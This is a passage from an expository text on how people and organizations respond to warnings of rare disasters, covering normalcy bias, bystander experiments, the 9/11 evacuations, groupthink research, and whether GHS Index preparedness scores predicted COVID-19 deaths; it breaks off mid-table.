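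Sociologists had already described similar behavior. In a 1986 survey of disaster research, Thomas Drabek wrote that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. They then try to confirm the warning by turning on the news, calling relatives or watching the neighbors, a behavior sociologists call milling. Drabek later found that most people told by officials to leave check with four or more sources before deciding.

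If people are biased toward normality, they should explain away a second warning as easily as the first, but if they are looking for confirmation, they should leave once a clear second warning arrives. Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster, but a single percentage means little when the behavior ranges from finishing an email to refusing to leave a flooding house.

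### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the best-known experiment on ambiguous danger in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Male students at Columbia University sat in a small room filling out a questionnaire while the experimenters let smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. If nobody reported the smoke within six minutes, the experimenters stopped. By then the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

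| Who was in the room | Rooms tested | Someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Three students who did not know each other | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |

If each of the three strangers had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Part of the difference was that students in groups took longer to notice the smoke, about 20 seconds compared with about 5 for students alone, according to a textbook account published by Lumen Learning. But the students sitting with actors did notice it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the experimenters' description of nine of the ten "doggedly working on their questionnaires" while the room filled with smoke.

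Students who stayed in the room said afterward that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. They thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. This is a clear example of normalcy bias. But most students who saw the same smoke alone reported it. The presence of other people made the smoke seem ordinary, and a fixed habit of mind cannot explain why students reacted differently when they were alone.

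FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, gives the two usual explanations: people in groups feel less personal responsibility, and other people's passivity inhibits them. The second seems more important here, because the students were in danger themselves, not just leaving a victim for somebody else to help.

The smoke experiment's one-in-ten result comes from only ten students, so its 95% range is wide, from under 1% to about 45%. That is still below the range for students alone, about 53% to 90%. Later research supports a more modest effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less when the emergency was dangerous. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) found that at least one bystander stepped in during 91% of 219 public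 conflicts recorded by security cameras in three countries. Most of this research concerns helping a victim, so it tests the smoke experiment's finding only indirectly. It suggests, though, that the presence of others matters most when people cannot tell whether anything is wrong.

### Leaving the World Trade Center

The attacks of September 11, 2001, produced much better evidence about delay in a real emergency. The first plane hit the North Tower at 8:46 a.m., and the second hit the South Tower 16 minutes later. About two years afterward, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began collecting survivors' accounts. Its investigators telephoned 803 survivors, chosen at random from lists of people with badges for the towers.

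Half of the North Tower survivors from floor 76 and below had started to leave within 3 minutes of the crash. On floors 77 to 91, nearer the impact, half had started within 5 minutes. Some people left at once while others waited more than 15 minutes, according to Fire Engineering's *People in Fires*. The crash had disabled the public address system, so people had to decide among themselves.

People closer to the damage took longer to start leaving. NIST's statistical model links the delay to milling. *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, by Kuligowski and Mileti, presents the same model separately. People's floor, whether they encountered smoke, fire or damage, and whether they sought more information all helped predict how long they took. In the South Tower, people who felt in more immediate danger also tended to seek more information, which is hard to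 reconcile with the idea that people delayed because they thought everything was normal.

The delay mattered much more in the South Tower than in the North Tower, where nobody above the 91st floor could get out, however quickly they reacted. NIST estimated that 107 of the roughly 1,500 occupants who died in the North Tower had been below the 92nd floor, and some of those may have been trapped or injured. In the South Tower, about 630 occupants died, but only 11 of them had started below the 78th floor, the lowest that the plane hit. People higher up had 16 minutes before the second impact, and about three-quarters of them got below the impact zone in that time. Around 9:00 a.m., an announcement told occupants to return to their offices, and some of those who stayed may have been obeying it rather than misreading the danger.

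NIST could interview only survivors. This hardly affects the North Tower medians, since about 7,400 people escaped and only 107 died on the floors where escape was possible. It matters more for the South Tower, where the people who waited longest above the 78th floor were the least likely to live. Two or more years later, survivors also had to remember intervals of a few minutes. Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2012), in *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, also found that times varied widely, but they call the evacuation largely successful because an estimated 87% of occupants got out in less than two hours.

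### Whether normalcy bias explains anything

"Normalcy bias" is often just a name for people's delay in leaving. If the only evidence for the bias is that people were slow to leave, the bias cannot also explain why they were slow. An explanation would have to predict who will delay and what would make them move. NIST's model does this in part, and the smoke experiment does it by varying who else is in the room.

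Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert, but develops afterward as they try to make sense of the emergency. On this view, normalcy bias partly reflects hindsight. For example, the same call to a colleague before leaving the office looks sensible if the alarm was false and foolish if the building burned. Yamori's argument does not fit the smoke experiment well, since the experimenters recorded who stayed in the room during the experiment.

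Checking before acting is often the right choice when most alarms are false. It depends on how long the check takes compared with the time left, and people in the World Trade Center in 2001 could not know how much time they had. Sixteen percent of the evacuees had been there for the 1993 bombing, and that experience gave them little reason to expect a collapse. Clearing the North Tower's offices in 1993 took three or four times as long as the towers stood after the planes hit in 2001.

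### Learning the odds from experience

People who have gone years without a disaster may underestimate the risk of one even if they haven't misread any warnings. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 Israeli students simple choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others could press each of two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

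One of the six problems resembles buying insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, each time in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight.

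The students who learned from experience pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied.

If an event has a chance *p* in each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% event and 50 trials, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Suppose 1,000 managers have each overseen 50 product launches, with a 1% chance of disaster on each launch. About 605 will never have seen a disaster, 306 will have seen one, and 89 will have seen two or more. Managers who estimate the risk from their own records will put it at either zero or at least 2%, so none will arrive at the correct figure of 1%.

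The average of all 1,000 records would still be close to 1%, so an organization that pools them can estimate the risk well, while one that relies on what most of its managers have seen will ignore it. But pooling works only if the trials are separate. Colleagues who have lived through the same 50 years share a single record of pandemics and financial crises, so asking more of them adds no information.

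A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Fifty trials without a disaster are only about 1.6 times as likely when the risk in each trial is one in 1,000 as when it is one in 100, so a manager who began with good reasons to believe the higher figure should hardly change their mind.

Researchers have argued about how much of the 2004 result is psychological. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replied in 2006 that sampling error could account for it, since the students may have correctly weighed the outcomes they saw. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people also give rare events too little weight. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) conducted the largest test, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people.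 They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained even with almost no sampling error. Its size also depended heavily on the kind of gamble. Klingebiel and Zhu attribute part of the gap to good sense, because a handful of draws cannot justify much confidence about which option is better.

Knowing the odds of a rare loss may not keep people cautious for long. Ido Erev and others have described experiments in which people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. Those who were told the odds tended at first to accept the certain loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds they came to prefer the gamble. An official who has read a sound estimate of a rare danger could similarly lose interest after a few quiet years.

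### Near-misses

When disasters are rare, people can still learn from near-misses. Suppose a fault appears on 10% of launches and causes a disaster one time in ten. The chance of disaster is then 1% per launch, and 60% of managers will have seen none after 50 launches. But 99.5% will have seen the fault at least once, which is evidence of the danger if they recognize it.

People often do not react to unfamiliar danger. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but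 did not necessarily lower their estimate of the chance of failure. This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA before the Challenger accident, although the experiments took place in a single sitting rather than over years.

Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarizes research in which even professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near-miss.

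Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near-miss may make people either more or less cautious. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, explains that people who see a near-miss as a disaster that "almost happened" tend to prepare, while people who see it as a disaster they avoided tend to relax. She also cites a study of South Carolina, where many residents evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. That false alarm played only a minor role in whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. False alarms therefore do not always make people ignore the next warning, although the Israeli example of 1973 might suggest that they do.

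### From individuals to organizations

The sampling arithmetic does not depend on psychology, so it applies unchanged to organizations. A company that has made 50 launches has the same 60% chance of a clean record as a student who has pressed a button 50 times. But the company can also consult insurers, historians and competitors, so it can learn about the risk more easily than the student and has less excuse for not knowing about it.

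The near-miss findings have some direct support from inside an organization. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes an analysis of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognize near-misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. NASA did not assign its leaders' priorities at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the difference. Dillon also notes that researchers still need to study what happens when people who drew opposite lessons from near-misses must decide together.

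The smoke experiment is a looser comparison because it tested strangers who had no assigned duties and little reason to speak to each other. Executives know their colleagues, can ask for advice and often have a legal duty to act. Groups that talk may also face pressure to agree, which the silent students did not.

Evacuation is an even looser comparison. Office workers who leave for a false alarm lose perhaps an hour, and they are deciding about their own safety. A government that prepares for a rare disaster spends money it cannot recover, often to protect people who will be at risk after its current leaders have gone. Milling does resemble an official's request for another study, such as the one TEPCO's Sakae Muto made in 2008 after hearing the tsunami estimate for Fukushima. But an executive may commission a study either to learn whether a warning is true or to avoid spending money on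 protection, and evacuation research cannot distinguish between these motives.

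## Experiments and case studies on groupthink

Unlike the students in the smoke experiment, people who decide about large dangers usually do so in meetings with colleagues they have reason to stay on good terms with. The best-known theory of how such meetings go wrong is groupthink, which the Yale psychologist Irving Janis set out in a 1972 book and revised in 1982. Many people now use the word for almost any bad decision by a committee, and some of Gowing and Langdon's interviewees applied it to colleagues who simply thought alike. Janis's theory was more specific, and much of it has done poorly in tests. There is better evidence for two simpler problems: groups neglect facts that only one member knows, and people keep bad news from their superiors.

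### Janis's theory

Janis asked why talented advisers had led American presidents into fiascoes. In an early draft of his article *Groupthink*, he traced these failures to the advisers' desire for agreement. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) presents his finished theory as a chain from conditions to symptoms to defects.

The only necessary condition for groupthink is a cohesive group, meaning one whose members value belonging to it, but cohesion alone is not enough. The risk rises when the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader promotes a preferred answer, it has no methodical procedure, or its members share a background and outlook. Stress also raises the risk, for example when a threat is serious and nobody expects to find a better solution than the leader's.

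Under these conditions, members seek agreement, and eight symptoms appear. They feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. They also put pressure on dissenters, censor their own doubts and wrongly believe everyone agrees. Some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group.

The symptoms then produce seven defects in the decision. The group considers too few alternatives and objectives, does not re-examine its first choice or the options it rejected, searches poorly for information, favors facts that support its choice, and makes no contingency plans. The last defect is closest to a failure of imagination, since a group with no contingency plan is unprepared even for a danger it has heard about.

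Janis used Pearl Harbor as one of his cases. When the intelligence chief of Admiral Husband Kimmel, the naval commander in Hawaii, reported that the Navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, a landmark near Honolulu. Janis took the shared laughter as a typical sign of groupthink. Wohlstetter attributed the surprise attack's success to the mass of misleading signals, which would have confused Kimmel's staff whether or not they were a close-knit group.

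### The Bay of Pigs

Janis's main case was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when about 1,400 CIA-trained exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. *Lessons Unlearned* (Warner, 1998) describes CIA officers gathered around a radio three days later as the exiles' commander reported that he had nothing left to fight with. President John F. Kennedy's advisers had accepted that the American role would stay secret, that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, and that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army.

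Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memo to President Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push the matter further. Three officials outside the group also objected, but Rusk did not pass on their objections. At the most important meeting, the president asked his advisers to vote one by one but skipped Schlesinger.

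By Janis's own account, though, the president knew about serious objections. He had Schlesinger's memo, and he had invited Senator William Fulbright to argue against the plan in front of the group. Nobody took up Fulbright's points, so the group's main failure was that it didn't discuss the objections.

Schlesinger's silence also fits the theory poorly, because he did not change his mind about the invasion. Janis distinguished groupthink, in which members sincerely adopt the group's view, from deliberate silence out of fear of punishment. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and found this kind of outward compliance in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam.

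In 1998 Roderick Kramer of Stanford re-examined the same two decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis didn't have. He concluded that the wish to keep the group close mattered less than Janis thought. In his view, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted to avoid a loss that would damage his reputation. As a candidate, Kennedy had accused the previous administration of weakness over Cuba, so cancelling a plan he had inherited from it would have been embarrassing.

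The historian Piero Gleijeses (1995), who also used newly declassified papers, emphasized a misunderstanding between the CIA and the White House. CIA planners expected Kennedy to send American forces if the invasion was about to fail, but Kennedy meant it when he ruled them out. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) still explains the decision through group dynamics, attributing it to a "runaway norm" that escalated among the advisers.

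These explanations call for different remedies. If Kennedy feared the political damage from canceling the invasion, bolder objections from Schlesinger might have changed little. If the problem was a misunderstanding, somebody needed to ask the CIA what it would do if the president refused to send troops.

### Tests on other historical decisions

Janis compared the failures he attributed to groupthink with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The missile crisis is a useful comparison with the Bay of Pigs invasion because Kennedy and many of the same advisers took part in both decisions. But Janis knew how each case had ended when he classified it. McCauley counted how many of eight suggested conditions for groupthink each decision had met. He split the missile crisis into two decisions, an early one to respond with force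 and a later, more careful one to use a naval blockade.

| Decision | Groupthink? | Conditions present, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Yes | 8 |
| Escalation in Vietnam | Yes | 6 |
| Missile crisis: respond with force | Yes | 6 |
| Bay of Pigs | Yes | 5 |
| Invasion of North Korea | Yes | 5 |
| Missile crisis: use a blockade | No | 5 |
| Marshall Plan | No | 4 |
| Pearl Harbor | Yes | 3 |

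The Marshall Plan's planners, whom Janis considered free of groupthink, met more of the conditions than Kimmel's staff did. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, so neither condition can explain why only some showed groupthink. McCauley found that the best predictors were isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushed a view, and members who were alike.

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, made the most rigorous test of this kind. They studied ten decisions with a Q-sort, in which a reader ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the group in a historian's account. They then compared each ranking with ideal pictures of groupthink and of careful deliberation. The results matched Janis's classification of his seven cases. They also classified the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not two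 military rescues that Janis had suspected. One of those rescues, the 1980 attempt to free American hostages in Iran, failed badly, so the method did not simply label every failure as groupthink.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly each step in Janis's theory predicted the next. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted that members would seek agreement, which in turn predicted the symptoms of groupthink and then defects in decision-making. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to seeking agreement. Ten cases are few for a statistical model with so many parts, and the historians knew the outcomes when they wrote.

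In 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tested the last step in the groupthink theory, that flawed decision-making leads to worse outcomes. They scored American decisions in 19 international crises for the seven defects and found that decisions with more defects tended to turn out worse for the United States. This is a good reason to care about procedure, but the study did not examine whether closeness among the advisers had caused the defects.

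### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters can assign people to friendly or unfriendly groups before anyone knows how the decision will turn out. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies. In one of the earliest, Matie Flowers (1977) asked student teams, some of friends and some of strangers, to solve a crisis over a school employee. Flowers trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

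Other experimenters also failed to confirm the predicted effects of cohesion, which is supposed to be the theory's central condition. Carrie Leana (1985) found that members of less cohesive groups held back more information, the opposite of what Janis predicted. People may find it easier to disagree with friends. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although they saw tentative signs of a harmful effect in large groups held together by personal liking.

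Directive leadership has much more support, but some of the findings behind it are almost true by definition. As Aldag and Fuller point out, a group will naturally explore few alternatives if its leader prevents open exploration of them. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the theory in 25 years and noted that few experiments produced the bad decisions that are supposed to be groupthink's hallmark.

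Aldag and Fuller concluded that there was "little support for the full groupthink model". No study had tested all of it, and none had produced results entirely consistent with it. They also objected that researchers who study only fiascoes cannot learn what causes them, since successful groups may behave the same way. They criticized the experiments because the participants were students working on imaginary problems. This weakens the evidence against groupthink as well as the evidence for it, since a failure to produce groupthink among students does not show that a cabinet in a crisis is immune.

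Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory and argued that a partial set of symptoms could count as groupthink. A group with no enemy, for instance, cannot stereotype one. This is reasonable but looser than the standard Janis set in 1989, when he wrote that an analyst should find practically all the symptoms, as well as the conditions and the defects. If the standard is loose enough, nearly every committee qualifies, because most groups seek agreement and feel confident once they reach it. Aldag and Fuller regard self-censorship and mindguards as more distinctive signs.

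### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also miss a danger without any pressure to conform. Suppose three managers must decide whether to go ahead with a launch, and there are four reasons to launch and seven equally good reasons to delay. All three know the four reasons to launch and one of the reasons to delay. Each also knows two reasons to delay that the others don't. Each manager therefore knows four reasons to launch and three to delay, and comes to the meeting in favor of launching, even though the group as a whole knows more reasons to delay.

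If the three managers told each other everything, they would delay the launch. But if each has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact, a fact all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. On average, each manager would hear 1.2 of the four reasons to delay that they didn't already know, and would leave with about 4.2 reasons to delay and four to launch, which is nearly a tie. If people also argue for the side they already favor, and mention reasons against it only 15% of the time, the average number of reasons to delay falls to 3.6 and most such committees would launch.

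The numbers of reasons come from an illustration in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, and the chances of mentioning a fact are invented. In the paper's experiment, groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good qualities. When every member read everything about all three candidates, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. When each member read only some of A's good qualities, although the group as a whole had them all, 7 of 38 groups (18%) chose A.

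Discussion did not correct the bias. In one version of the experiment, 61% of students favored candidate B before the discussion and 75% favored B after it, even though the experimenters had told everyone that the others might have different information. All seven groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred A beforehand.

Researchers have repeated this result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups whose members all had the full information were about eight times as likely to choose the best option as groups that had to piece it together. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) summarizes another analysis, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which found that groups spend most of their time on information that members already share. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three chose between two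 professors, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

Groups can fail this way even when their members' interests don't conflict. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave group members the same goals and paid them for good choices, yet most groups chose the worse option. People also forget some of what they have read, so a fact known to only one person may be lost without anyone suppressing it.

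Garold Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that group members discussed more unshared information when everyone knew who had expertise in what. Stasser and Titus had expected early disagreement to help too, but it made no difference in their experiment. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that it did help in a 2006 study of 135 three-person groups. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong answer almost never found the right one, while groups that began divided did better, even when every member was initially wrong.

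Unlike these groups, real committees can consult documents and call witnesses, and their members often know who the experts are. But they can also be at a disadvantage, because the person who knows the decisive fact may not be in the room. The FBI agent in Phoenix and the agents who arrested Moussaoui in 2001 never met to compare what they knew.

### Silence toward superiors

A person may also know that a fact matters and decide not to mention it. In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory, without new data, of why this becomes a habit across whole organizations. They argued that managers dislike negative feedback, and that many believe employees are self-interested, management knows best and agreement is healthy. These managers therefore centralize decisions and create no formal route for criticism. Employees compare experiences and conclude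 that speaking up is dangerous and useless.

Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed it in 2003 with interviews of 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, most often because they feared being seen negatively. This percentage is less alarming than it sounds because a single occasion was enough to count. James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) had better data on when people do speak up, from 3,149 employees and 223 managers of a restaurant chain. Employees who considered their manager open to ideas made more suggestions, partly because they felt safer. Because this was a survey, the influence could also run the other way, with managers becoming more open to people who bring them good ideas.

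In an experiment, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2013) made some group leaders feel more powerful before a task. Those leaders talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. This agrees with the groupthink experiments on directive leaders, and neither finding depends on how close the members are.

Employees who fear speaking up may be right about how their bosses will react. Burris found in 2012 that managers rated people who challenged existing practice as worse performers than people who supported it, and were less likely to back their ideas. Most of this research concerns everyday suggestions. Warning of a disaster may be easier because more is at stake, or harder because a false alarm is embarrassing. The case of the EU officials whose superiors discouraged bad news about Tunisia and Ukraine suggests that high stakes do not remove the fear.

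### Assigned dissent and imagined failure

Janis recommended that leaders withhold their preferences at first, invite outside experts, and hold a second meeting to discuss remaining doubts. He also favored assigning someone to argue against the group. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether an assigned critic works as well as someone who actually disagrees.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an excerpt from Nemeth's book, describes the method. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. The third either agreed or argued for a high payment, in some groups as a sincere opinion and in others because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for a high payment were worded identically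 in both cases.

Afterward, participants listed their thoughts. The devil's advocate had mainly prompted thoughts supporting the view participants already held. In another experiment, published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position. Varol (2018) notes that a devil's advocate was hardly better than no dissenter at all. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

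Nemeth measured participants' thoughts and the solutions they proposed, but did not test whether groups avoided disasters. Other evidence is more favorable to using a devil's advocate. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that adding a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. A devil's advocate made groups less likely to keep backing a losing option if their members had disagreed from the start. An assigned critic may therefore be most useful when someone in the group already has doubts and needs an opportunity to express them.

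Another remedy is to have people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it under the name "premortem". In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either past or future and either certain or uncertain. People gave fuller explanations, with more reasons based on specific events, when they took the outcome as certain. Whether the event lay in the past or future made little difference. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were correct. Their study therefore does not support a claim that managers often read and that goes back to it, that the premortem improves people's ability to identify the correct causes of future outcomes by 30%.

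Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. Some imagined that the plan had failed, while others used methods such as listing its disadvantages or writing a critique. Confidence in the plan fell most among those who imagined failure. Lower confidence is useful if people had trusted the plan too much, but the experiment couldn't show whether they had because it didn't test the plan in an outbreak. Premortems take little time, so it is reasonable to try them while better evidence is lacking.

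### Groupthink as an inquiry's finding

Official inquiries still use the term groupthink, as Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry did in 2024 when it criticized pandemic planning and recommended red teams. Such a finding can easily seem to confirm itself, as the Challenger accident shows. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer searched the presidential commission's report on the accident for statements that supported or contradicted groupthink. They found 88, with twice as many supporting it as contradicting it. But the commission had written its report to explain a bad decision. Esser and Lindoerfer conceded that many of the faults they counted would fit any theory of poor decision making, and they had no successful launch decision for comparison.

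Investigators with access to minutes, drafts and diaries can establish several parts of Janis's account. They can show that a leader stated a preference before anyone else spoke, that a member who had written down doubts kept quiet in the meeting, or that somebody withheld an objection from the group. They can also ask each witness what they knew that others did not, and check whether the minutes mention it.

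Before blaming an error on the group's closeness, investigators would need to compare the meeting with others in which an equally close group decided well. They should also distinguish members who were persuaded from those who only kept quiet, because persuaded members need new evidence, while quiet ones need protection for speaking up. If the relevant fact never reached the meeting, "groupthink" is the wrong diagnosis. In October 1973, for example, Israel's ministers would not have learned what their own analysts believed by discussing the situation better.

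## Pandemic preparedness scores compared with COVID-19 deaths

Official inquiries examine failures, so they have few successes to compare them with. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers could compare governments that did well with those that did badly. The researchers also had a preparedness score for each country, published just before the pandemic began.

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Its first edition, in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Several early studies of the pandemic found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths, a result some researchers call the GHS paradox. Much of this pattern came from how countries counted deaths, how old their people were and when the virus reached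 them. Researchers still disagree about whether countries with higher scores did better.

### How the index works

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, created the GHS Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. *GHS Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) describes 140 questions in six categories. Five categories cover how well a country can prevent outbreaks, detect them, respond quickly and treat the sick, and whether it keeps to international agreements on health security. The sixth, risk environment, covers political stability, the quality of government and other conditions that can affect how hard an outbreak is to control.

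About 110 researchers spent a year collecting and checking answers for 195 countries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). They used only public information. They invited every government to review its data, and 16 responded.

Under this method, a country gets no credit for a good plan it keeps secret, but it may get some for publishing a plan it could not carry out. The makers tried to limit this problem by also asking whether countries tested their capacities. Few could show that they did, and fewer than 5% of countries required a yearly test of their emergency operations center.

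The average score was 40.2, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States scored 83.5 and led four of the six categories but ranked 19th on risk environment.

In February 2020, as the virus spread, the World Economic Forum published an article about the index under the headline *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies*. The headline emphasized the ranking, but the article said that no nation was fully prepared.

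### Why early studies found more deaths in higher-scoring countries

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared countries' scores on the index with the COVID-19 deaths per million people that they had reported by July 1, 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per million, with a correlation of +0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores account for about 10% of the variation between countries. The correlation was similar, +0.37, for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO).

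Reported deaths are a poor basis for this comparison, because a country with more laboratories and better records will detect more of its COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared the deaths each country had reported by the end of 2021 with an estimate of its true total. High-income countries had reported 74.6% of their deaths, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa 8.8%. If a country in each group lost 200 people per 100,000 and reported deaths at its group's rate, the high-income country would record about 149 of those deaths and the sub-Saharan country about 18, so the high-income country's death rate would appear about eight times higher.

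The correlation between preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look*, followed 20 European countries whose scores ranged from 45.6 for Bulgaria to 77.9 for the United Kingdom. In July 2020 the correlation between score and reported death rate was +0.52. It had vanished by the end of that year, and by the end of 2021 it was −0.71. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Researchers who published in the first months were partly measuring where the virus arrived first.

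Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, so it does not rely on each country's diagnoses. If 100,000 deaths were expected in a country in a year and 112,000 occurred, the excess is 12,000, or 12%. The count includes people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* estimates that the pandemic caused 5.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 10.0 million in 2021. But many poor countries do not record all deaths, so researchers must estimate their totals with statistical models.

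Countries with older populations still look worse on excess mortality, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated that age structure explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died, though with a wide margin of error. Rich countries tend to have older populations and higher preparedness scores.

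### Adjusting for age

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both undercounting and age in 183 countries. They took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington. They then calculated a comparative mortality ratio, or CMR, for each country:

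CMR = excess deaths ÷ Σ (*uᵢ* × *pᵢ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the COVID-19 death rate in age group *i* in the United States, and *pᵢ* is the number of people in that age group in the country under study. The sum over all age groups is the number of deaths the country would have had if each age group had died at the US rate. A ratio above 1 means the country had more deaths than this.

The table shows how the adjustment works for two invented countries of 10 million people. The assumed COVID-19 death rates are 0.5 per 1,000 Americans under 60 and 10 per 1,000 Americans aged 60 and over.

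| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People under 60 | 7 million | 9.5 million |
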